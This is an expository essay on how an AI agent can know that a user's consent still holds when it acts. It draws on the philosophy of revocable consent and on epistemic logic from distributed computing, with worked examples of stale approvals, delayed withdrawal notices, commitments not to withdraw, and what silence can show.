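# Knowing that consent still holds at the moment an AI agent acts

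## Consent as a fact that can change

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running code, sending messages, editing files or spending money. Some of these actions need the consent of a person or organisation, called the principal. Principals usually give consent ahead of time, in an approval, and can withdraw it before the agent acts. An agent can therefore have a perfect record of an approval and still be unable to tell, when it acts, whether the principal still consents.

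For example, a user approves an agent's release of a new software version at 9:00 and withdraws consent at 9:20. At 9:30 the agent, which has not received notice of the withdrawal, releases the software.

Three facts about that half hour differ in whether they can change and whether the agent can tell. "Consent was given" becomes true at 9:00 and stays true whatever happens afterwards. Logicians call such a fact stable. "Consent holds now" is true at 9:10 and false at 9:30, and the agent can't see the change because it happens on the user's side. "The agent has received no notice" (a notice is a message telling it of the withdrawal) can also change, but the agent can check it at any moment in its own message log. This makes it a local fact, meaning one that the agent knows whenever it is true.

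| Fact | At 9:10 | At 9:30 | Stable? | Local to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent was given | true | true | yes | yes, if the agent keeps the approval |
| Consent holds now | true | false | no | no |
| The agent has received no notice | true | true | no | yes |

An approval record is evidence that the user consented when it was made. If a user approves an action at 9:00, the record will be the same at 9:30 whether or not the user withdrew consent at 9:20. How well it indicates consent at 9:30 depends on other facts, such as how often this user changes their mind and how quickly a withdrawal reaches the agent. If the user did withdraw at 9:20, the record is then a stale approval, which accurately records past consent that no longer holds. Giving the agent a better memory would preserve the record more faithfully, but the approval would still be stale.

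### Why a person can take consent back

An AI agent needs to know whether consent still holds because consent, unlike a promise, can be withdrawn. Someone who lets a neighbour cut across the lawn can take the permission back, but someone who promises to help a friend move house cannot cancel the obligation by announcing a change of mind. Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, asks why. Dougherty's principle is that, outside binding contracts, present dissent outweighs past consent as long as the dissenter is in a suitable state of mind. Autonomy alone does not explain this, because a person bound by their own earlier decision is still governing themselves.

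Dougherty answers by comparing two rules a society might live by, one under which a person's latest word counts and one under which their first consent binds them. The binding rule helps people plan. But people learn more and revise what they care about over time, and they also give permission too freely. A man who tells his boyfriend to come into the house whenever he likes will want that permission back when the two become enemies. Anyone who wants to be held to their word can add a promise to revocable consent. Dougherty thinks these points favour revocability without settling the matter, and so adds that people make fewer mistakes about present consent than about past consent, because they can usually just ask.

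That second argument applies poorly to the software release. It relies on cases of bodily contact, where both people are in the room. Here the agent and the user are apart, and the agent has a clear record of the 9:00 approval but can't easily find out what the user wants at 9:30. Dougherty grants that the quality of the evidence varies from case to case. The case for letting the user withdraw therefore rests mostly on flexibility, and allowing withdrawal makes it harder for the agent to know whether consent still holds, a problem that rarely arises when consent is given face to face.

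The newest argument for revocability does not help much either. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, argues that valid consent must be revocable because nobody has the authority to take away their future self's power to protect their own body. Sun limits the claim to bodily consent and allows that consent over property can be irrevocable, as when someone gives a present. Dougherty's exception for contracts is similar. A landlord cannot evict a tenant on a whim, because the tenant relies heavily on the permission and the landlord loses fairly little by being held to it. So a software approval is revocable by default, and though the parties could agree to make it binding for a while, most approvals come with no such agreement.

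### When a withdrawal takes effect

Suppose the user decides to withdraw consent at 9:15, sends the withdrawal at 9:20, and the agent receives it at 9:40. When did consent end? Philosophers have argued mainly about how consent begins, but their positions suggest answers.

*The Ontology of Consent* (Alexander, 2014) argues that consent is a state of mind in which a person waives their objection to an act. Words and signatures are evidence of that state, and they affect how much to blame someone who acts with or without them. Applied to withdrawal, this mental view implies that consent ended at 9:15, before the user had touched a key. *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (Dougherty, 2019) defends the rival behavioural view, on which consent requires outward behaviour and, in high-stakes cases, communication. The user's private change of mind at 9:15 would then have no effect on consent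 until 9:20. A stricter version also requires uptake, meaning that the other party must understand the message. If withdrawal requires uptake too, consent lasted until 9:40 and the agent released the software with the user's consent.

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, raises a good objection to the uptake requirement. If consent needs uptake, then when someone grants permission by email, their control over their own rights depends on the recipient's spam filter. The objection seems at least as strong for withdrawal, where a lost message would leave the user bound to something they had tried to stop. But giving and withdrawing consent need not follow the same standard. Sun argues for a high standard for giving consent and a low one for revoking it, since acting on someone without consent wrongs them in a way that holding back after they have consented does not.

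The mental view of consent also works against the interests of the party who acts. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, argues that consent exists partly so that people can do valuable things together without the risk of wronging each other. Consent can serve this purpose only if people can observe it and detect when it changes. If permission depends on a hidden attitude, the person acting faces what Bolinger calls normative opacity, meaning they cannot track the facts that determine whether they have permission. Bolinger therefore proposes that communicating consent is enough to give real permission, whatever the consenting person privately thinks, unless they have cancelled it or the other party's best evidence undermines it.

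The user's silent decision at 9:15 therefore leaves the permission in place. It is harder to say whether the message sent at 9:20 ends the permission then or when it arrives at 9:40. The requirement that consent never change undetectably favours the time of arrival, while the giver's need to stay in control favours the time of sending. Bolinger's account clearly rules out treating any good evidence of consent as permission. For example, a nurse might hand a doctor a consent form that appears to have the patient's signature when, because of a mix-up, the patient never signed it. A doctor who then operates may be blameless but has still wronged the patient.

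Several writers try to accommodate both sets of interests. Renzo keeps the mental view, except that someone who deliberately leads a friend to believe the car is available cannot silently revoke permission to take it. This exception would not help the agent, because a user who sent a message at 9:20 has misled nobody. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, suggests that acts of consent must be public, because part of their value lies in two people understanding each other. In an earlier passage that Renzo quotes, Healey applies this idea to withdrawal too, calling for mutual knowledge of whether consent "has been given or revoked". Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, thinks the impasse comes from looking for a single thing that determines what is permissible. For Keiser, mental states and behaviour each change what is permissible,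 with weights that depend on context, so consent might be partly gone at 9:15.

If withdrawal takes effect only when the agent receives it, "consent holds" means "consent was given and no notice has arrived". The agent can check that in its own records, so the problem of knowing disappears, but only by definition, and a principal who cannot reach the agent cannot end consent. It seems better to separate whether consent holds from whether the agent can know that it does, and to let the user's act of withdrawal at 9:20 end consent at 9:20. If consent instead ended at 9:15, the agent's position would be slightly worse. Law sometimes fixes the moment by rule. Under the Australian data-sharing rule listed by the Data Standards Body (2021), for example, consent ends at once or up to two business days after receipt, depending on the route of withdrawal.

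### What it means for an agent to know

The standard way to make "the agent knows" precise comes from distributed computing, the study of separate machines that coordinate by exchanging messages. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) defines a run as one complete possible history of a system, here the agent, the principal and everything around them, over discrete moments of time. For the release, a moment can be a minute. A point is one moment in one run. At each point the agent has a local state, which is all the information it can use to decide what to do. For a language-model agent, that would include the text in its context window, any memory files it can open, the results from its tools and, if it has one, a clock.

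An agent knows a fact at a point when the fact is true at every point, in every possible run, where the agent has the same local state. Moses writes this as K, so K(consent holds) means the agent knows that consent holds. An agent can know only what is true, because the actual point is always one of the points where the fact must be true.

Two runs are enough to see the definition at work.

| Time | Run A | Run B | Agent's local state in both runs |
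|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | User approves | User approves | Approval received |
| 9:20 | Nothing happens | User withdraws; the notice is delayed | Approval on file, no notice, clock at 9:20 |
| 9:30 | Consent holds | Consent does not hold | Approval on file, no notice, clock at 9:30 |

The user approved in both runs. If the user also approved in every other run that matches this local state, the agent knows at 9:30 that consent was given. But consent still holds only in run A, so even in run A the agent does not know that it holds.

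What an agent knows depends on which runs are possible, and that depends on how people have built the system. In one of Moses's examples, Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and it arrives at time 2. Alice knows at time 2 that Bob has it if messages always take exactly one step, but not if messages can get lost, even though the events of the run are the same in both cases. Similarly, run B belongs in the table only because notices can be late.

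The definition does not depend on a view about minds. Moses applies it to the switch of a bedside lamp. When the switch is off, it "knows" that the lamp is unlit. When it is on, it "knows" that the lamp is lit, but only if no possible run contains a burnt-out bulb. Knowledge here means available information, which an outside observer ascribes to a component by asking what its state rules out. An agent therefore knows everything its information settles, however hard the conclusion would be to work out. A proof that an agent does not know something shows that no reasoning from the same information could establish it, whereas an agent proved to know something may still fail to use the information it has.

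A fact is stable if, in every run, once it is true, it stays true. A fact is local to an agent if the agent knows it at every point where it is true. Perfect recall is the assumption that an agent's local state preserves everything the agent has observed. Full recall takes a lot of storage, as Moses notes, but remembering that one particular event happened, such as consent being given, takes a single bit.

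A principal who requires that an agent never act without consent is also requiring it to know that consent holds whenever it acts, provided that the agent's local state determines what it does. Moses proves this for any fact that must be true whenever an agent performs an action. For example, a cash machine that may pay only customers with good credit has to turn away a creditworthy customer when its line to the bank is down. To see why the result holds, suppose the agent releases the software at 9:30 in run A without knowing that consent holds. Then there is a point where the agent has the same local state but lacks consent, such as 9:30 in run B. Because its local state determines what it does, the agent releases the software there too and breaks the rule. A language model that picks its words partly at random meets the condition on local state only if the random draws count as part of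 that state. The result also doesn't apply if the principal would accept an occasional release on a stale approval, since that is a weaker requirement.

Statements about time need just three operators. "Always" means that a fact is true now and at every later moment of the run. "Next" means that it is true one moment from now. "Once" means that it is true now or was true at some earlier moment. A fact is stable if, when it is true, it is always true. "Consent was given" can be written as "once, the user approves", and any fact that begins with "once" is stable. "Consent holds" has no operator, so its form does not guarantee that it will still be true a minute later.

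### Long tasks, queues and delegation

A user has far more time to change their mind when an agent works through a task for hours or days than when an assistant acts seconds after hearing "yes", and approvals for long tasks tend to come at the start. Queues add a further delay between approval and action. If the agent schedules a release at 9:05 to run at 9:30, the program that carries it out may check only the queue, so a withdrawal that reached the agent at 9:25 might not stop it. When the agent delegates, the user may withdraw consent from the one agent they know about while another, which they have never dealt with, has the job.

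Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day workshop in March 2026 at which thirty experts discussed such problems. Existing consent mechanisms, they write, typically treat consent as a single event that ends once the user has agreed and the service has acted. But agents retry failed steps, fall back on alternatives and set off chains of sub-tasks with no human present. If the user withdraws consent partway through, the withdrawal may not reach every agent involved, and those it misses may carry on as if the user still consented. Some effects can't be undone by then. An agent booking a restaurant, for example, may already have given the user's address to one provider before the booking fails and it tries the next. These are the experts' judgements about what can go wrong, and they don't include a count of how often it happens. Incidents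 in deployed products are more direct evidence of that.

Jenkins and colleagues expect the obvious remedy, asking the user again before every step, to fail as cookie banners did, because people who see the same question all day stop reading it. The alternatives they describe include hard-coded gates around certain actions and agents that ask only when they depart from the expected path. They leave open where to set the threshold for asking.

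## Proof that remembering an approval is not knowing that it holds

Remembering an approval is not enough for an agent to know that consent still holds, so the agent may need to ask its user again. The argument has two parts. First, an agent that must never act without consent has to know that consent holds whenever it acts. Second, an agent can lose that knowledge while it waits, even if it forgets nothing and always knows the time. Below, c stands for "consent holds", and Kc means that the agent knows that consent holds.

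### The knowledge of preconditions theorem

The first part is the theorem already applied to the 9:30 release. Moses calls it the knowledge of preconditions principle. Consent is a necessary condition for releasing the software if, in every possible run, c is true whenever the agent releases it. If the agent's local state also determines whether it releases the software, then Kc is a necessary condition too. The general proof takes four steps.

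1. Suppose that at some point P the agent releases the software without knowing that consent holds.
2. By the definition of knowledge, there is a point Q, in this run or another possible one, where the agent has the same local state as at P but c is false.
3. The local state determines whether the agent releases the software. The agent releases it at P, so it also releases it at Q.
4. At Q, then, the agent releases the software while c is false. Since consent is a necessary condition for the release, no such point exists, so P does not exist either.

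None of these steps depends on what c is about. Moses points out that the theorem holds regardless of message timing and whether agents communicate through messages or shared memory. It also holds outside computing. If a legal system must jail only guilty people, the judge has to know that the defendant committed the crime. If a jellyfish never stings its own flesh, the cell that fires the sting needs information that establishes whether it is about to hit that flesh.

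Knowledge is also sufficient, because nobody can know something false, so an agent that releases software only when Kc is true never breaks the rule. If the principal wants a guarantee, then, the agent may act exactly when it knows that consent holds.

This gives a way to find faults in an agent's design without waiting for an accident. *Fire!* (2021), a paper on protocols for separate machines, describes showing that agents act without the necessary knowledge as a very effective way to prove a protocol incorrect. Suppose an auditor examines a run in which the user approved a software release at 9:00, never had second thoughts, and got the release they wanted at 9:30. If the agent did not know at 9:30 that consent held, the auditor can conclude that the design is faulty, because the same agent will release the software in another possible run where the user has withdrawn consent.

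The condition about local states is that the agent's local state completely determines whether the agent performs the action. Moses calls such an action "conscious", though the term does not refer to awareness. A deterministic program that gets a turn at every moment meets the condition. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) restates the theorem for such programs and notes that the same local state leads to the same action only if the program is active at the time.

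The theorem would fail without the condition. Suppose the online service that publishes the software checks for withdrawals itself and refuses any release that the user has called off. The agent sends the same command at 9:30 whether or not the user has withdrawn, but the software comes out only if the user still consents. Consent is then necessary for the release, but the agent does not know that it holds. The theorem still holds because the agent's local state determines only whether it sends the command, and sending the command does not require consent. The theorem applies instead to the service, which has to know that consent holds when it publishes.

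### Agents that sample their outputs

Agents built on language models seem to fail the condition, because they can do different things in the same situation. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how this happens. The agent's software assembles a context from the user's goal, the conversation so far, any stored material it has retrieved and the available tools. The model then scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. A decoder picks one token and adds it to the context, and the process repeats until the output is complete. The software then parses the output into an action, such as a call to a tool, and carries it out.

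In their worked example, an agent handling a refund request has four possible next tokens. Looking up the order has a probability of 0.637, passing the case to a human 0.202, asking a question 0.142 and denying the request 0.019. Given the same context, a decoder that always takes the most likely token will look up the order every time, while one that samples from the probabilities will sometimes choose one of the other three.

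Sampling could break the theorem only in an unusual case. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at 9:30 and releases the software if it lands heads, and the system has only two possible runs. In one, the coin lands heads and the user still consents. In the other, it lands tails and the user has withdrawn consent. This agent never acts without consent, but if its local state doesn't include the result of the toss, it doesn't know at 9:30 that consent holds, so the theorem fails for this agent.

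The repair is to count the random choice as part of the local state. Once the agent has seen heads, it does know that consent holds, because heads comes up only in the run where the user consents. This definition of local state is natural for a language model, because the sampled tokens are already in the context when the software parses them. By the time the agent releases anything, its local state includes the output that triggers the release. The same output then leads to the same action, as long as the parser is deterministic and the local state also includes anything else the parser uses. Hydari and Iqbal list retries, timeouts and fallback rules among the things that can change the action at this stage.

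Computers usually sample with a deterministic procedure that only looks random, so one could count the random number generator's internal state instead. Hydari and Iqbal show that fixing this internal state, along with the model's weights, the context, the decoding settings and the numerical conditions under which the model runs, makes the output a fixed function of the agent's state. But the numerical conditions can vary. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can slightly change the total, and that order can depend on how many requests a server is processing together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a user who submits the same prompt repeatedly can get different outputs because the server has grouped it with different numbers of other people's requests.

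Running many calculations in parallel is not enough to cause the effect. In a test in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor gave the identical result each time. The effect is also not always small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of about 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on the batch size. Some software removes the dependence on batch size, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving systems have begun to adopt it.

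An agent can't see other people's requests, so those requests can't be part of its local state. Recording the output avoids this problem because all the numerical variation happens before the output is complete. It is therefore the better repair, at least for agents that run on shared servers.

Adding the output to the local state gives the agent knowledge of consent only if the random choice carries information about the user, as it did in the coin example. In an ordinary system, the agent can sample an output that orders the release whether or not the user has withdrawn, so seeing that output doesn't tell the agent which is the case. The theorem then holds even without the repair. If the agent can release the software at one point without knowing that consent holds, then consent is absent at some other point with the same local state, and the agent can sample an output that orders the release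 there too. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, call such random choices mixed actions and prove a counterpart of the theorem for conditions that need to hold only with high probability.

### Two runs with the same observations

The second part of the argument needs an agent that has an excellent memory and an accurate clock but still stops knowing that consent holds. Suppose the agent logs every message it receives and everything it does, with the time of each. Its local state at any minute is this log and the clock reading. It receives the approval in the same minute that the user gives it.

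The only possible runs are A and B from the earlier example. In run B, the delayed notice of the 9:20 withdrawal reaches the agent at 9:40. The table tracks the agent up to the release.

| Time | Consent in run A | Consent in run B | New entry in the agent's log, both runs | Kc, both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | holds | holds | approval received | true |
| 9:19 | holds | holds | none | true |
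| 9:20 | holds | does not hold | none | false |
| 9:30 | holds | does not hold | software released | false |

*Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, by Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, gives the standard definitions of a shared clock and of perfect recall, and the agent meets both. A system is synchronous, meaning that it has a shared clock, if an agent never has the same local state at two different times. That is true here because the agent's local state includes the clock reading. An agent has perfect recall if, whenever its local states at two points match, it has gone through the same sequence of local states on the way to each. That is also true here, because two logs that agree at 9:30 agree about every earlier minute.

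At 9:00 the user consents in both runs, so the agent knows that consent holds. At 9:20 consent ends in run B, but the agent's local state is still the same in both runs, so it no longer knows that consent holds.

In run B, the agent stops knowing that consent holds because nobody can know this after consent has ended. In run A, the user consents all morning, nothing happens at 9:20, and the agent's log is complete and correct. Yet the agent knows at 9:19 that consent holds and no longer knows it at 9:20.

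*Knowledge And The Action Description Language A* assumes an ideal agent whose knowledge never decays and who has no trouble retrieving it. The agent looks at a coin on a table and sees which side is up. After the coin is tossed, the agent still remembers what it saw, but it no longer knows which side is up and has to look again. The agent in the release is worse off, because it does not even find out whether the user has made a new decision.

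Having only two runs makes the system unrealistic in one way: in run A the agent regains its knowledge at 9:40, when the absence of a notice rules out run B. This happens only because 9:20 is the one minute at which the user can withdraw. Suppose the user can withdraw at any minute from 9:01 onwards and notices always take twenty minutes. At 9:30 an agent with no notice can rule out a withdrawal at 9:10 or earlier, but it can't rule out the twenty possible withdrawals from 9:11 to 9:30. At every minute after 9:00, the user could have withdrawn too recently for the notice to have arrived, so the agent knows at 9:00 that consent holds and never knows it again.

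If notices took one minute, only one of those twenty runs would remain at 9:30, the one in which the user withdraws at 9:30. That run is enough to rule out knowledge, since the agent knows that consent holds only if it holds in every run that fits the agent's information, however unlikely. More generally, adding runs to a system can't create knowledge that consent holds, because it only adds points at which c might be false. So in any more realistic system that contains runs A and B with the same local states, the agent still doesn't know at 9:30 that consent holds.

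### What perfect recall preserves

If the agent knows at some moment that consent holds, then at every later moment of the same run it knows that consent once held.

The proof uses Lemma 2.2(d) of Halpern and colleagues, one of several descriptions of perfect recall that they show are equivalent. Let (r, n) be moment n of run r. An agent has perfect recall if and only if, whenever it has the same local state at (r, n) and (r′, n′), then for every moment k up to n in run r, there is a moment k′ up to n′ in run r′ at which it had the same local state as at (r, k). In other words, if two histories look the same to the agent now, each stage it remembers from one also occurred in the other.

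Suppose the agent knows at 9:00 in run r that consent holds, and take any later moment of that run, such as 9:30. Let (r′, n′) be any point at which the agent has the same local state as at 9:30 in r. By the lemma, at some moment k′ no later than n′, the agent in run r′ had the local state it has at 9:00 in r. In that state the agent knows that consent holds, so consent holds at every point where the agent is in that state, including (r′, k′). So at (r′, n′), consent once held. This is true at every point that fits what the agent has observed by 9:30, so the agent knows at 9:30 that consent once held.

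The proof did not use the clock. If the agent has one, k′ must also be 9:00, because the agent never has the same local state at two different times. The agent then knows when consent held as well as that it held. Without a clock, it might know that the user once consented but not whether that was a minute or a month ago.

The argument also shows that the agent later knows it once knew that consent held, because at (r′, k′) it knows that consent holds. This is slightly stronger than knowing that consent once held. Halpern and colleagues give a general axiom for "since", which states that if the agent has known one thing ever since a moment when it knew another, then it knows that this is so. Taking a logical triviality for the first thing and c for the second gives the stronger result.

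Renne, Sack and Yap (2014), in *Logics of Temporal-Epistemic Actions*, express perfect recall as the rule that if an agent knew yesterday that something was true, it knows today that it was true yesterday. They keep this separate from a condition they call persistence of facts, under which basic facts never change from one step to the next. If both conditions held, an agent that knew yesterday that it had consent would know today that consent held yesterday and, because basic facts never change, that it still holds. Perfect recall alone tells the agent only that consent held yesterday. Persistence of facts does not hold for consent, because the user can withdraw it.

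An agent with perfect recall can therefore still lose knowledge. Witzel (2010), in *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators*, warns against reading "perfect recall" as "keeps everything it knows" and gives a different kind of example. Someone who knows that they don't know a fact must lose that knowledge when they learn the fact. In the two-run system, the agent loses knowledge while learning only the time. Real language-model agents also lose parts of their context, so they fall short of perfect recall, but a larger memory would at most give them the recall of the agent in the table.

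Delegating the action does not help either. Suppose the first agent asks a second to release the software, and the second may do so only after the request. Moses proves a theorem about such ordered actions for agents that remember having performed them and whose local states determine what they do. If a stable fact is a necessary condition for the first action, the second agent must know that the first agent knows that fact. "Consent was given" is stable, so the theorem can apply to it. But the proof depends on the fact staying true after the first action, and "consent holds" can become false if consent is withdrawn between the request and the release.

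### Knowing that consent will last

An agent with perfect recall also keeps any knowledge it already had about the future. Halpern and colleagues discuss two axioms of this sort, in which □ means "always", ○ means "next", and φ stands for any statement.

The axiom K□φ → □Kφ holds in every system with perfect recall. If the agent knows that φ will always be true, then it will always know φ. The lemma also proves this. If the agent can't tell some later point apart from another point, then on the way to that other point it was in the same local state in which it knew that φ would always be true. So φ has been true in that run ever since, including at that other point. Because this holds for every point the agent can't tell apart from the later one, the agent still knows φ there.

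Under the axiom K○φ → ○Kφ, an agent that knows φ will be true at the next moment will know φ when that moment comes. The axiom needs both perfect recall and a shared clock. With both, any two runs that look the same to the agent at 9:20 also looked the same at 9:19, so if the agent knew at 9:19 that φ would be true at 9:20, then φ is true at 9:20 in every run that still fits its observations.

A clock makes a difference when consent begins after a delay. Suppose that a message reads "my consent starts one minute after you receive this", and that the consent then never ends. An agent without a clock receives the message and hears nothing more. It immediately knows that consent will hold a minute later, because that is true however long ago the message arrived. Once the minute has passed, an agent with a clock would know that consent holds, but this agent doesn't, because it can't tell that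 the minute has passed.

Neither axiom helps with the software release. If we substitute c for φ, the second becomes K○c → ○Kc. To use it at 9:19, the agent must already know that consent will hold at 9:20. But it knows only that consent holds at 9:19, and in run B consent ends a minute later. The first axiom requires the agent to know even more, namely that consent will never end.

The release requires a principle that carries present knowledge forward without such a guarantee, Kc → ○Kc. The two-run system proves that this principle does not follow from the two axioms. The system has perfect recall and a shared clock, so both axioms and all their consequences are true in it, but at 9:19 Kc is true and ○Kc is false. The missing step is Kc → K○c, from knowing that consent holds to knowing that it will still hold a moment later. An assumption about how long consent lasts could supply this step,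 and Kc → ○Kc would then follow by K○c → ○Kc.

No further law about memory or clocks fills the gap. Halpern and colleagues prove that K○φ → ○Kφ, together with the usual rules for knowledge and for time, is enough to derive every formula that holds in all systems with perfect recall and a shared clock. Their result covers a language whose operators for time are "next" and "until". In that language, a shared clock without perfect recall adds no axiom.

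An early conjecture held that the axiom K□φ → □Kφ captured all of perfect recall in systems without a clock, but van der Meyden showed that it did not. Halpern and colleagues instead use a stronger axiom, which implies that if an agent will not know at the next moment that consent holds, it does not know now that consent will always hold. An agent that loses its knowledge of consent therefore never knew that the consent was permanent.

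### Approvals that arrive late

In the two-run system the agent knew at 9:00 that consent held, but only because the approval arrived in the same minute the user gave it. Suppose instead that messages take five minutes, so the agent receives the user's 9:00 approval at 9:05. The user might have withdrawn consent at 9:03, but notice of that would not arrive until 9:08. The agent's log at 9:05 is the same either way, so the agent does not know that consent holds. It didn't know at 9:00 either, because it had not yet heard from the user.

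The user may thus have withdrawn consent by the time the approval arrives. If the user can withdraw at any minute after approving, this agent never knows, in any run, that consent holds. It lost no knowledge by waiting, since even if it had released the software the instant the message arrived, it would have acted without knowing that consent held.

From 9:05 on, the agent knows that consent was given, because in this system an approval arrives only if the user sent one. A delay doesn't affect that inference, because "consent was given" stays true while the message is in transit. The earlier proof doesn't establish this knowledge, since it assumed an agent that knew consent held. An agent can therefore know permanently and with certainty that its user once consented, without ever having known at any moment that consent held at that moment.

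### Acting and guaranteeing consent

Suppose that the user can withdraw approval at any minute after giving it, that no sign of a withdrawal reaches the agent in the minute it happens, and that approvals also take at least a minute to arrive. Under these assumptions, the user can always have withdrawn approval without any sign of it having reached the agent yet. Suppose also that the agent's local state, including any sampled output, determines whether it releases the software.

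Suppose an agent releases the software at minute t, after the user has approved. In another possible run, everything is the same through the minute before t, but the user withdraws consent at t. No sign of that withdrawal has reached the agent at t, so its local state is the same in both runs, and it does not know that consent holds. By the knowledge of preconditions theorem, consent therefore cannot be a necessary condition for its releases, and in the second run the agent releases the software without consent.

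Under these assumptions, then, no agent can both release the software and guarantee that the user consents when it does. An agent that guarantees this must never release the software, even in runs where the user would have welcomed it.

Sending messages faster or asking the user again just before the release narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the user replies "yes" at 9:29 and the agent receives the reply at 9:30, the agent knows that consent held at 9:29. That is much better evidence than an approval from 9:00, and a sensible user might well be satisfied with it, but the user could still have withdrawn consent at 9:30.

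If an approval arrives instantly, the agent can release the software in the minute of the approval, as it could have at 9:00 in the two-run system, provided the release also takes effect in that minute. Now suppose a release begun at 9:00 takes effect at 9:01, nobody can stop it in between, and the user must consent when it takes effect. The necessary condition for starting is then ○c, that consent will hold at the next moment. By the same theorem, the agent must know ○c when it starts, and it doesn't, because the user can withdraw consent at 9:01.

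The result also assumes that consent ends when the user withdraws it, not when the notice arrives. A user who wants withdrawal to take effect immediately and still wants the agent to get things done has to change one of the other assumptions. They could promise not to withdraw for a while, leave the final check to a service that learns of withdrawals immediately, or accept that the agent will sometimes act on an approval that has been withdrawn.

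## Assumptions that carry knowledge of consent forward

An agent that knows at 9:00 that its user consents can still know it at 9:30 if something rules out a withdrawal it has not heard about. A binding commitment from the user does this, and a final check in the same step as the release can too. If withdrawal notices are guaranteed to arrive quickly, the agent knows only that consent held a few minutes ago. If a rule delays the effect of a withdrawal, the agent knows that the approval still counts, but not that the user still consents. The agent can't provide any of these guarantees itself, so it depends on someone else to keep them.

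### A commitment not to withdraw

An agent with perfect recall and a clock can know that consent holds now without knowing that it will still hold a moment later. To know that as well, it needs only a persistence assumption, which states that consent that holds now will continue to hold for a stated time. For one minute, the assumption is c → ○c, where c again stands for "consent holds" and ○ for "a minute from now". If the agent knows this and knows that consent holds now, then a minute from now it will know that consent still holds.

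1. Kc. The agent knows that consent holds.
2. K(c → ○c). It also knows that if consent holds now, consent will hold a minute from now.
3. K○c. An agent knows whatever follows from things it knows, so by lines 1 and 2 it knows that consent will hold a minute from now.
4. K○c → ○Kc. This is the axiom that Halpern and colleagues use for agents with perfect recall and a shared clock.
5. ○Kc. By lines 3 and 4, the agent will know a minute from now that consent holds.

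Now suppose the user's message at 9:00 reads "I approve the release, and I give up the power to withdraw until after 9:30". In every possible run with this message in the agent's log, consent that holds at any minute from 9:00 to 9:29 also holds a minute later. The agent has the message and a clock, so it knows this at each of those minutes. Applying the five lines thirty times takes the agent from Kc at 9:00 to Kc at 9:30, when it may release the software. Run B, in which the user withdraws at 9:20, is no longer possible. Line 2 fails at 9:30 because the user can withdraw at 9:31, and at 9:31 the agent no longer knows that consent holds.

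The same message solves the problem of late approvals. If the user sends it at 9:00 and it arrives at 9:05, the agent then knows that the user consented at 9:00 and that consent can't have ended since. With an ordinary approval delayed by five minutes, the agent never knows that consent still holds.

Only the user can make this commitment, and a promise may not be enough. If a user promises not to withdraw, but withdrawing at 9:20 would still end consent, run B remains possible and line 2 is false. The user has to agree in advance to give up the power to withdraw, for example in a contract under which an early withdrawal has no effect. If an approval system ignores its cancel button, a user who presses it is still objecting, and ignoring the objection does not turn it into consent. The arrangement also has to rule out consent lapsing without a withdrawal, for example because the employee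 who approved the release leaves the company at 9:15 and loses the authority to approve it.

The commitment must also end at some point. If the agent could use line 2 at every later minute, c → ○c would be true at every later minute, so consent that held at 9:00 would hold at 9:01, at 9:02, and so on forever. "Consent holds" would become a stable fact, just like "consent was given", and the user could never withdraw. The agent can therefore know permanently that consent holds only if consent is irrevocable.

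The end time also limits when the agent can start. If publication takes three minutes and nobody can stop it once it has begun, the agent must start by 9:27 to rely on a commitment that lasts through 9:30.

### What silence shows

A user who wants to stay free to withdraw at any minute can offer prompt notice instead. Suppose the user's approval app sends a notice in the same minute as any withdrawal, every notice arrives within five minutes, and the agent reads its messages before it acts. By 9:30 the agent has received no notice. If the user had withdrawn by 9:25, a notice would have arrived. This is true in every possible run that matches the agent's log, so the agent knows that consent held at 9:25. It doesn't know whether consent held after that, because a notice could still be on its way.

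In general, if notices take at most d minutes, silence until time t shows that consent held at t − d.

| Time, with no notice so far | Latest minute at which the agent knows consent held | Withdrawals still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | 9:00 | 9:01 to 9:05 |
| 9:20 | 9:15 | 9:16 to 9:20 |
| 9:30 | 9:25 | 9:26 to 9:30 |

This would have prevented the release in the original example, because notice of the 9:20 withdrawal would have arrived by 9:25. But if the user withdraws at 9:27, the agent may still release the software at 9:30 without consent. Waiting longer doesn't solve this. At 9:35 the agent can establish that consent held at 9:30, but to act at 9:35, it needs to know that consent still holds at that time.

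An agent can learn something from silence. Lamport's *Using Time Instead of Timeout for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (1984) explains how one machine can send another a message by not sending one. The two agree that at time T the sender will either transmit something or stay silent, and that silence has a fixed meaning. The receiver waits until its own clock reads T + δ + ε, where δ is the longest a message can take to prepare and deliver and ε is the largest possible difference between the two clocks. If nothing has arrived by then, the receiver acts as if it had received the agreed message. The clock difference also matters for the release. If notices take up to five minutes and the clocks can differ by one minute, silence until 9:30 on the agent's clock rules out only withdrawals made at 9:24 or earlier on the user's clock.

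*Null Messages, Information and Coordination* treats a machine's silence at a given time as informative only if the machine could have sent a message then, meaning that it does so in at least one possible run. An app with no cancel button, for example, is silent whether or not the user still consents. The paper also states its result only for stable facts, which stay true once they are true. The result therefore applies to "consent held at 9:25" but not to "consent holds", so it covers only what the agent can learn about past consent.

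The knowledge of preconditions theorem also applies to a sender that stays silent, because Goren and Moses (2018), in *Silence*, treat staying silent as a choice, like performing an action. If the app may stay silent only when the user consents, it must know that the user consents whenever it stays silent. An app that restarts at 9:24 and has lost the user's latest input doesn't know this, so it has to send a message even though the user may not have withdrawn consent.

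#### When the sender can fail

A crashed app is also silent. Lamport notes that if machines fail only by halting, silence can mean "I have failed". Goren and Moses show that the receiver can still infer that either the fact in question holds or something has failed.

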